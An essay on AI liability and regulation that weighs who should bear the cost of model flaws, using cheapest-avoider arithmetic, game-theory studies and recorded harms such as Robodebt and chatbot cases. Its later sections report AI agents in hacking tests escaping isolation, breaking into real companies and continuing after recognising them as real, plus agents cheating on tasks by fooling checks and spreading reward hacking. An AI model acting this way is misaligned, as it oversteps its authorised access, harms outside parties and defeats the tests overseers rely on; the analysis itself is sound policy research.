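Suppose a general model has a flaw that makes it obey instructions hidden in the documents it reads. A thousand businesses have deployed the model, and the flaw costs each of them an expected $100,000. The developer could retrain the model for $5 million, or each business could install its own filter for $20,000. Either fix would remove 80% of the loss.

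| Who repairs the flaw | Cost of repair | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Every deployer | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| The developer | $5 million | $20 million | $25 million |

The developer can prevent the harm at the lowest cost here, but only because so many businesses use the model. Its repair would cost $5 million, while filters would cost $20,000 per deployer, so the two options cost the same at 250 deployers. Above that number, the developer's repair is cheaper. With 100 deployers, the filters would cost $2 million in total, and the developer should leave the repair to its customers.

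Who can prevent harm at the lowest cost depends on how many deployers share the flaw, not on how general the model is. A flaw in a narrow model that reads scans in 1,000 hospitals affects as many deployers as a flaw in a chatbot used by 1,000 businesses of different kinds. A flaw in a very general model with 40 business customers affects far fewer. General models are more likely to have many deployers, because more kinds of business can use them.

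### A flaw that only a hospital can see

Now suppose the model misreads one hospital's records. The hospital marks its most urgent patients with a 5, but the model learned from records in which a 1 meant most urgent. The expected loss is again $100,000, and the hospital can remove 80% of it by spending $20,000 on better instructions and a test with its own data.

The developer never sees these records, so it can't find the mistake. It can only block all medical answers. Programming the block might cost very little, but the cost of a precaution includes the benefits people lose because of it. If a million people each lost medical answers worth $10 to them, blocking would cost $10 million. Even if 200 hospitals had such flaws, repairing them locally would cost only $4 million.

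The hospital is therefore the cheapest avoider of the triage-code flaw, and the developer is the cheapest avoider of the hidden-instruction flaw, even though the model is equally general in both cases. Who the cheapest avoider is depends on how far the flaw reaches and what type it is, in particular whether the developer can find and fix it without destroying much of the model's value.

A more general model tends to have more deployers, which favours repair by the developer, but it also ends up in more settings that the developer knows nothing about, which favours local repair. Generality matters only through these two effects. A law that made the developer's liability rise steadily with generality would work well for the hidden-instruction flaw but badly for the triage-code flaw.

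### When both sides have to act

Sometimes the cheapest solution involves more than one party. After the developer fixes the hidden-instruction flaw, each deployer still faces an expected loss of $20,000. A filter that removes 80% of that loss would save $16,000, so it isn't worth buying for $20,000. But if filters cost $10,000, the cheapest plan would be for the developer to retrain the model and every deployer to install a filter. The total cost, including remaining expected losses, would be $19 million, compared with $25 million if only the developer acted.

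A rule that puts the whole loss on the developer gives deployers no reason to buy the filter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about any party that could reduce a harm but has no exposure to it. It objects that the person who approves an AI agent's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not.

Under pure strict liability, victims recover all their losses and so have no financial reason to take care. Accident law's standard answer is a defence of contributory negligence, under which the injurer pays unless the victim was careless. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that this defence restores the victim's reason to take care. The hospital's patients can't install filters, so with AI the adjustment for carelessness has to happen between the companies. The patient could recover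 in full, and the hospital would pay a larger share if it had skipped a filter worth buying.

The court would then have to know that a $10,000 filter was worth buying and a $20,000 one was not. Reed and colleagues favour a looser standard for regulation. They would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible, but also hold its suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm.

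### How much of the activity takes place

The repairs described so far are forms of care, but people can also reduce accidents by doing less of the activity that causes them. Negligence law is poor at encouraging this, as Weil argues in his case for strict liability. Schäfer and Schönenberger give the example of an activity worth 100 to the person who does it. Proper precautions cost her 80, and the accidents that still happen cost other people 30. If she takes the precautions she isn't negligent, so she pays only the 80 and goes ahead for a gain of 20, although the activity makes society worse off by 10. Under strict liability she would pay 110 and stop.

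Shavell explains that courts usually define negligence by care alone, because they lack the information to judge how much of an activity is too much. He mentions that research and development decisions would also be hard for courts to judge. Courts would probably also struggle to judge how widely a developer should release an AI model, which is a good economic argument for making developers strictly liable for the harm that remains after reasonable care.

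But the hospital also decides how much to use its triage assistant. It could use it for every patient or only when the ward is overwhelmed, and if the developer paid for all the harm, the hospital would have less reason to limit its use. Shavell concludes that none of the usual liability rules leads both sides to choose the right levels of both care and activity.

The developer could try to solve this by adding the expected harm to its price. In the earlier example, that harm was 4 pence for a shop conversation and £2 for a triage conversation. If the model handled equal numbers of each and the developer charged the average, both customers would pay £1.02 per conversation. The shop would be paying about 25 times its expected harm and would probably cancel, while the hospital would be paying about half of its own. To avoid this, the developer would have to charge different prices for different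 uses, so it would need to find out what its customers were doing.

### Deployers that cannot pay

Liability also works badly when the party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost can't pay the damages. Suppose a small integrator with $2 million in assets deploys a coding agent for its clients, and the agent causes a $50 million loss. The integrator would pay 4% of the loss and go bankrupt.

Suppose an integrator that can pay at most $2 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the integrator expects to pay only $20,000. It would therefore refuse to spend $100,000 on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent five times that much expected harm. Shavell (2005) shows that parties with too few assets take too little care and engage in the risky activity too often. The integrator may even be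 able to charge less than a richer competitor that expects to pay for all the harm it causes.

Legislators could require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. A $50 million requirement would solve the problem for this product, but it would also exclude small firms whose products do far more good than harm. Legislators could instead require insurance. With full cover, the integrator would pay a premium of about $500,000 without the safeguard and almost nothing with it, so it would buy the safeguard.

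This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2004) finds that compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care when insurers can't observe that care, and may then be worse than an asset requirement. Care is hard to observe with AI products because a customer can switch off an approval step long after the insurer's inspection. An insurer could also exclude harm caused by AI from its policy. The integrator, which might not notice the exclusion, would then have only its own $2 million to pay for such harm.

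A third remedy is to make somebody richer liable as well. Shavell's 2008 article lists vicarious liability, which falls on a party with some control over the one that can't pay. A developer that hosts the model has such control because it can watch for dangerous use and close the account. Joint and several liability has much the same effect, because the developer would owe the $48 million that the integrator couldn't pay.

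The developer would then have a reason to check its customers' safeguards, or to refuse small customers in dangerous fields. But it would also pay for some flaws in triage code that it could not have found, so the rule is worth adopting mainly where deployers are poor and the possible losses are large.

### What contracts can move

Companies may use contracts to shift the liability that the law assigns them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract between an original developer and a business that modifies its model can affect which of them bears the risk of liability. In theory, such contracts could correct a legislature's mistake about who should be liable. If the law made 1,000 deployers liable for the hidden-instruction flaw, each could pay the developer $5,000 towards retraining instead of spending $20,000 on the filter.

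Each deployer would do better still if the other 999 paid. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar problem in a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing customers. Together, the customers may be willing to pay the provider for more safety work, but each negotiates its own fee, so they don't pay for it. A developer that is legally liable faces the whole $100 million itself, so it will spend the $5 million without having to collect money from the deployers.

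Tsoy also finds that dividing an existing liability differently between the provider and its customers has no effect on safety when the companies negotiate over safety work as well as price and nobody goes bankrupt. The provider recovers its share through higher fees. Under those conditions, much of the debate about who should pay would be irrelevant. But a shop that accepts a developer's standard terms online doesn't negotiate over price or safety work, and those terms could shift the loss to the party least able to pay it. This is the best economic reason for the ban on indemnity clauses in the Future of Life Institute's model bills.

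Shifting losses through lawsuits is also expensive. According to Shavell, the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive. If a patient sues the hospital and the hospital then sues the developer, the parties have to pay lawyers for two lawsuits.

Contracts do even less for people outside them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that contracts divide the loss between provider and deployer but allocate nothing to the person harmed. Customers who understand a product's risks can demand a lower price for a dangerous one, but a patient whom the triage assistant puts at the back of the queue had no say in the price.

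### Weil's charge for disasters that have not happened

For the largest losses, every company in the chain is in the position of the integrator with $2 million. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil puts the largest available insurance policies at around $10 billion. At the $10 million per life that American regulators use, such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths. Weil proposes adding punitive damages to near-miss cases to deal with losses above this limit.

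His calculation starts with the risk the company took when it trained and deployed the system. The system he imagines in the interview has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people. It also has one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths. The second amounts to 8,000, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. At $10 million each, the expected harm is $81 billion. Courts would spread this over the smaller accidents that could lead to successful lawsuits:

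$$\text{punitive damages per case} = \frac{\text{expected uninsurable harm}}{\text{expected number of related lawsuits}}$$

With 20 such lawsuits, each would carry about $4 billion in punitive damages.

Almost all of the $81 billion comes from the chance of extinction, which nobody knows how to measure. If a jury believed an expert who put that chance at one in ten million, the total would fall to $9 billion. Weil replies that juries need only be roughly right on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. He also thinks the way a system failed would be evidence of what its developer should have known. Such evidence may narrow the disagreement, but if experts' estimates still differed by a factor of ten or more, the damages could be close to arbitrary.

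Weil would make these damages high only in cases where the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. If the shop's chatbot promises a refund it shouldn't, a better script would fix the problem without reducing catastrophic risk. If the coding agent ignores an order to stop, the remedy would probably help with larger dangers too. Weil acknowledges in the comments on his summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that without this condition companies might work hard to eliminate the small accidents while leaving the catastrophic risk almost unchanged.

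He also concedes there that the method would work badly if companies expected few warning accidents. He therefore proposes that legislators require companies to carry insurance before they train or deploy an advanced system. A company that underrated the risk would then have to convince an insurer, which might not make the same mistake. The amount of insurance would rise with the system's dangerous capabilities, so a narrow virology model could need more cover than a broad chatbot. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, which introduces a talk by Weil, still lists this requirement alongside strict liability and punitive damages.

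American courts could not easily adopt the whole scheme. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, the Constitution limits their ratio to ordinary damages, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. Legislation would also let companies know what to expect before the first accident, and courts have no credible way to give that notice.

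If one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third sells the result, Weil would let a victim sue all three. Each company whose own step was abnormally dangerous would be strictly liable, and the others would be liable only if they were negligent. An integrator that only connected a dangerous model to a hospital's records might owe nothing if it had been careful.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) answers critics who see liability as a stopgap until regulators are ready. He stresses in the interview that, under liability, the government doesn't have to know which precautions work, because the companies with the expertise have to find out. Calabresi and Hirschoff give the same reason for assigning liability to the party best placed to decide. The argument is persuasive when a developer has billions of dollars to lose, but much less so when it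 is nearly bankrupt.

### A game between a developer and a specialist

Preventive duties can also go to the wrong party. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study a minimum safety standard that binds the developer of a general model, a specialist that adapts it for one field, or both. The game has five steps:

1. A regulator announces the minimum safety levels.
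2. The developer and the specialist agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and chooses its safety and performance.
4. The specialist adapts the model and can improve both.
5. Customers pay according to the safety and performance of the finished product.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

The simplest version leaves out performance. If $s_0$ is the safety level the developer reaches, $s_1$ is the final level and $d$ is the developer's share of the revenue, the two profits are

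$$U_{\text{developer}} = d\,r\,s_1 - c_0 s_0^2 \qquad U_{\text{specialist}} = (1-d)\,r\,s_1 - c_1 (s_1 - s_0)^2$$

where $r$ is the revenue from each unit of safety, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ set the cost of improving it. Because of the squares, each extra unit of safety costs a company more than the one before. The results are easiest to see with $r$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ all equal to 1 and a fixed, equal split of the revenue.

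| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A standard of 0.4 makes the finished product less safe, even though the product already reaches 0.5 without any rule. Without the rule, if the developer did no safety work, the specialist would choose to bring the product only to 0.25. Customers would pay little for it, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. With the rule, the specialist has to reach 0.4 whatever the developer does, so the developer can stop its safety work, save the cost and still collect half the revenue. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a profit of 0.04 and would otherwise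 make nothing.

With these numbers, a standard below 0.375 changes nothing, and one between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A standard above 0.5 can't lower safety, because the final product has to be safer than it would be without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that some range of standards lowers safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range narrows as the specialist's share grows. If the specialist keeps 80%, only standards between 0.45 and 0.5 lower safety.

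Safety standards for both companies can increase the profits of each. The companies wouldn't reach this result by agreement. Once the developer had raised safety to 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.25 by keeping its promise but 0.3125 by breaking it and adding only 0.25 to safety, and the developer would expect this. A legal minimum makes the promise reliable, which may partly explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

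Adding performance back makes the game more realistic, but the problem remains. Across 49,686 simulated games, weak standards aimed mostly at the specialist backfired when set just below the unregulated level of safety. In an example with three specialists, a standard for them alone made the product less safe in two of the three fields. When only the specialist was regulated, the developer tended to work on performance and leave safety to the specialist.

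### The assumptions behind the backfiring result

The most important assumption is that the specialist can make up for whatever safety work the developer leaves out. This is plausible for hidden instructions, which either a better model or a local filter can catch, but not for a tendency to deceive that comes from training. A specialist that couldn't remove that tendency would leave the market instead of breaking the law, so the developer would have to keep working on it. The problem also doesn't arise with the triage-code flaw, because the developer does no safety work there that it could withdraw.

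The game also depends on the companies fixing their revenue split before the developer starts work, and on a regulator that can measure safety on one scale and enforce the standard perfectly. The proof uses squared costs, though Laufer and colleagues expect similar results with other costs that rise steeply. Nobody in the game pays damages, but if the developer owed money whenever the finished product hurt someone, cutting its safety work would be less profitable.

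Tsoy changes several of these assumptions and finds no backfiring. In Tsoy's game, the provider does its safety work before negotiating fees, so it can charge more for a safer model, and its customers compete with one another. A minimum standard for the customers' finished products never reduces the provider's investment, although a very strict one may lead customers not to use AI at all. Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier game, which has simpler costs and does not directly model competition and bargaining.

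Tsoy's model also supports the argument about reach. The provider's return on safety work rises with the number of customers, and with enough customers the provider does so much that they don't need to do any. The provider may still do too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. The model excludes catastrophic risks and treats customers as identical, so it doesn't cover cases like a hospital with its own way of coding patients.

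Neither model uses data from real companies, and their results differ on whether a weak rule that applies only to specialists is dangerous. Adding a moderate standard for the developer is still a sensible precaution for flaws that both sides can fix, because it removes the danger in one model and does not reduce safety in the other.

### After the weights are public

A developer that hosts its model can install a repair once for every customer. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, a repair reaches only those who download the new version. If 200 of the 1,000 deployers do so, retraining costs $5 million to protect businesses that could have protected themselves for $4 million, and the other 800 still have the flaw. Before release, the same $5 million would have protected all 1,000. The developer may therefore be the cheapest avoider before it publishes the weights but not afterward.

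The developer also loses the ability to watch for misuse, close an account or recall the model. Tsoy finds that total safety investment is generally lower when businesses use an open-weight model, because they no longer benefit from a provider's continuing work.

Some deployers of open models will be impossible to find. When injurers often escape liability, Shavell's usual remedy is to raise the damages for those who are caught. If one in ten is caught, each one caught should pay ten times the harm, or $10 million for $1 million of harm. This fails if the injurer can't pay the damages or if nobody is ever caught. The original developer may then be the only party a court can reach, which is presumably why the ARCH Act would keep the developer liable for five years after release.

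*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to this kind of responsibility with a thought experiment. In a world where humans are still essentially apes, somebody finds a spring that gives people human intelligence. It would be absurd to hold the finder liable for everything that anyone ever did with that intelligence. The comparison fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because a company that hosts a model can cut off access. Unlike the finder, an AI developer can also test for dangerous abilities and leave hazardous material out of the training data before release. Liability should encourage those precautions, and a court could ask whether the developer took them without blaming it for every later use.

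In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting downloadable Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, so a recall would be slow even with companies that are easy to find.

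If one of these models harmed an Airbnb customer, the victim could easily find Airbnb, and Airbnb could afford to pay. Suing the Chinese developer and enforcing an American judgment against it would be much harder. Airbnb also chose the model, and can test it and control how its staff use it. It makes sense to hold a deployer like this responsible for ordinary harms, and to count the cost of the safety work that a hosted service would have done as part of the price of a cheap model. But a ten-person company can download the same model, and it will have the same trouble paying for a large loss as the integrator with $2 million.

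Often a company between the developer and the deployer stores the model or rents out the computers that run it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* suggests that governments encourage model hubs and hosting providers to adopt guidance for governing developers who use their services. A hosting company could respond to a complaint by suspending an account, which would cost far less than retraining a model. It could do nothing about someone who runs the model on their own computer. A rule that makes businesses responsible for models they modify, as EU law sometimes does, wouldn't help either unless the authorities first identified that person.

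## What recorded harms show about breadth and use

The economic examples used invented figures because nobody has measured most of the real ones. Both kinds of rule can still be tested against recorded harms. Some of the worst of these came from software that did one simple job.

### Simple software with power over people

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government reclaimed welfare payments through a scheme known as Robodebt. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight of the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and so to owe money. They had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

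When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the government's unlawful claims at A$1.73 billion or more against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

A capability-based rule would not have covered Robodebt, because the software was far too narrow. A use-based rule would be more likely to cover it, since a list of regulated uses like Colorado's includes essential government services. But the EU's AI Act probably would not have covered Robodebt, even though it lists decisions to reclaim benefits as high-risk, because it excludes software that only follows rules people wrote.

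Even a rule that applied to the scheme might not have stopped it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was unlawful without new legislation, and officials who disregard legal advice could also disregard an impact assessment. A right to have somebody with authority review the evidence would have helped more, because a few payslips were enough to expose the error.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used more sophisticated software, a model that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefit by the risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information about why the model had picked someone. Parents who had made small mistakes often had to repay tens of thousands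 of euros. An early estimate put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000, and the compensation programme has since recognised more than 40,000 victims. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

A use-based rule would have covered the Dutch model, and a documented risk assessment might well have exposed the citizenship factor. The rule would not have changed the harsh repayment rules, which caused much of the harm, or helped families whom fraud teams had selected without the model. A person reviewed these files, so the case also gives reason for caution about relying on human oversight.

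Face recognition is also narrow. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours, after software matched an old driving-licence photo of him to a blurry image from a shop's security camera. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States. The true number is probably higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software. In most of the counted cases, police could have cleared the suspect with basic checks, such as asking for an alibi.

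Colorado's list of seven purposes doesn't include policing, so its act wouldn't cover these arrests. Nor would any rule based on generality. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams bars the city's police from arresting anyone solely because of a face-recognition match, which is a rule based on use, though it came after the harm.

None of these systems was general, and Robodebt could do very little. The harm was serious because institutions with power over people applied the same mistake to a great many of them, or detained someone because they trusted a match. A law that applied only to general systems would have protected none of the victims.

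### Chatbots that drift into new uses

Breadth matters more when a product moves into a use nobody planned. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew Tessa, a chatbot it offered to people at risk of eating disorders, after it gave users advice on losing weight. Tessa had started as a narrow program that could give only prewritten answers. The company that ran it had since added generative AI, and the charity said it had not known about this.

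The charity's purpose for Tessa stayed the same, so a rule about use would have applied before and after the change. But an assessment of the original Tessa would have been useless for the new one. This suggests that a use-based rule should require a fresh assessment whenever a supplier replaces a narrow component with a general one, even if the customer's use stays the same.

A user can change the purpose of a general assistant alone, which is not possible with a model that only reads scans. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and within months was confiding in it about suicide, according to the lawsuit his parents brought after his death in April 2025. In a case doctors published in 2025, a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted ChatGPT and then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He spent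 three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. No employer, school or clinic stood between either user and the developer.

These uses are a small part of the total, so they are easy to leave off a list. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so that share was more than 340 million. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. The chatbot may have helped many of them, so this figure measures how many people a bad answer could reach, not how many were harmed.

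This is the best evidence in the record for putting some duties on the developers of broad models. It doesn't show that the duties should keep rising with breadth, since a model needs only enough breadth to hold a conversation to cause such harm. It also isn't evidence about companion apps, which companies design and sell as friends or romantic partners, a use that a legislator can easily name in advance.

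### Break-ins during safety tests

In 2026, several AI models broke into the systems of real companies while developers were testing the models' ability to hack. No customer was using the models, and some were never meant for release.

| Developer | Model | What it reached | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly an unreleased research model | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI, after a security alert |
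| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target, and several hundred rows of its data | Nothing during the runs; it continued after identifying the company as real |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software, and a security company's database | The public software library removed the package after about an hour |
| Anthropic | An unreleased research model | One company's application | The model, once it concluded that the target was real |
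| Meta | Muse Spark | One company's internal systems | Not disclosed |
| Google | Gemini | Three companies | The models, once they identified the companies as real |

The OpenAI case was the largest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and searched for the answers to their test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

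The cases at the other three companies began with a configuration mistake that left the models with access to the real internet during tests. A contractor called Irregular had built the tests, in which the models were trying to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its prompts had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

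Google's incidents happened in May, but the company confirmed them only in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly took no information from the three companies.

A rule triggered by deployment would have required nothing of anyone in these cases. A lawyer could argue that a developer testing its own model is a deployer because it is using the model under its own authority, but testing isn't on Colorado's list or on most others. The five-tier template in *IEEE Spectrum* comes closer to covering these cases, because it would confine hazardous functions to licensed facilities. Coverage here depends on when the duty starts, so a capability-based rule would do no better if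 its duties began only when a company put the model on the market.

Assigning responsibility only after deployment also leaves out testing, when protections are weakest because developers switch off some safeguards to measure what the model can do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. The same model can therefore be more dangerous to outsiders during a poorly isolated test than when customers use it.

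In the four companies' cases, the models' breadth also mattered less than their capability and autonomy. The models were general, but a narrow hacking agent with the same skill and open connection could have done the same damage. In each of Anthropic's runs, the model acted for between about 10 and 34 hours without human input.

### A fault in the test or in the model

The cause of these break-ins determines whether they count against the model or against the way people used it, and Anthropic changed its explanation of the cause. In July it called its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, because the models had been wrong about where they were. In a fuller assessment in September, it concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. Anthropic also disclosed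 a fourth incident, from January 2026.

The new view rests partly on an experiment in which researchers restarted the models from points midway through the original runs and edited the evidence they saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

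The unsealed test environment and the models' failure to stop were both real faults. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environment had been sealed, and sealing it was probably the easiest precaution. One contractor's mistake exposed outsiders to models from three developers, much as one flaw in a general model exposes many deployers. But sealing the environment doesn't correct a model's tendency to keep going despite evidence that it should stop, and only the developer can correct that.

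In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a separate test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Whether cheating rises with capability

If more capable models also misbehaved more often, that alone would make capability a good trigger for duties. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by fooling whatever checks their work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs that involved cheating for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios.

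| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table may mean little, since Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Neither point easily explains the large gaps, which are evidence against the idea that capable models cheat more. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models are among those that cheat least, and the rate for Claude Opus fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between versions 5 and 5.5. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than how capable it is.

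Anthropic found a similar improvement when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. That rate is still high, and the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. It is unclear how they would behave on a real network.

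The setting can greatly change how often AI agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with about 20,000 agents. In the first round, before agents could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated if they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

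Hard tasks have a similar effect. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. A low score on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks is therefore no guarantee for a customer who gives a team of agents an impossible job. This supports use-based duties, because the deployer chooses the job and the team.

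All these figures count only the cheating that somebody noticed, so a model that hid its cheating well would score better than it should. NIST, the American standards agency, describes its own counts as what its review tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model.

### How often and how badly

Gray Swan's figure measures *propensity*, or how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance. In one of the test's examples, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Breaking into a company to steal the answers would also count as one run with cheating.

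A model's cheating rate can be a misleading measure of harm because it leaves out how much damage each cheat does. If a model cheats in 62.8% of runs and each cheat costs $50, the expected loss is $31.40 a run. If a more capable model with access to a company's servers cheats in only 0.8% of runs but each cheat costs $10,000, the expected loss is $80 a run, more than twice as much.

Capability probably matters most because it affects how large the harm is. OpenAI reports that its models' cheating has become more complex as the models have become more capable. It also reports that looking up the answers, a common and usually harmless shortcut, was a main cause of the Hugging Face break-in. A weaker model with the same tendency to cheat would have failed to get out.

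Minor cheating may also be a warning of something worse. Cawley (2026) reports that argument in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. That is a good reason for developers to measure propensity and for a regulator to ask for the results. But propensity would be a poor basis for setting the amount of liability, because it leaves out what the model could do and what the customer connected it to.

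### What incident counts leave out

The main public sources don't allow a comparison of how many harms come from general and task-specific AI systems, which would be the obvious way to settle the dispute between breadth and use. The AI Incident Database collects cases mostly from news reports, and the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers them automatically from the news. Neither separates general from task-specific systems in its headline count. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers only general-purpose AI, so it has no task-specific group for comparison.

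The counts also give very unequal events the same weight. The AI Incident Database has one entry for Robodebt, which had 433,000 victims, and one for the arrest of Robert Williams. If narrow systems tend to cause a few enormous administrative failures and chatbots tend to cause many failures that each harm individuals, a count of entries will make chatbots look worse.

Some collections do record severity. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% (121 reports) severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they come from places such as GitHub and Hacker News, where programmers complain about coding tools, so they are unlikely to include harms such as a hospital patient's faulty triage.

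A harm enters these collections only if somebody notices it, knows that AI was involved and tells the public. Journalists are more interested in a chatbot than in a benefits formula. Victims may not know that they were harmed. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them, and those cases would be missing from every database if Anthropic had not searched its own records.

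A count also needs a denominator, the number of times people used the system. The number of reports is roughly

$$R = N \times h \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of uses, $h$ is the chance that a use causes harm, and $r$ is the chance that anyone reports the harm. A legislator wants to know $h$, but a database contains only $R$.

For example, a database might hold 300 reports about chatbots from a year with 900 billion messages, and 30 about scan readers from a year with 9 million scans. Chatbots have ten times as many reports, but their reports are 10,000 times rarer per use. If one in ten of the scan readers' harms leads to a report, and only one in 100,000 of the chatbots' does, then both harm someone once in every 30,000 uses. The same database is therefore consistent with chatbots being much less harmful per use than scan readers, or equally harmful. Comparing them per use is also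 difficult because a message and a scan are not very comparable units.

Growth in the count is just as hard to interpret. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* found 233 new cases in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 100 million to 300 million, so harm per user may have fallen.

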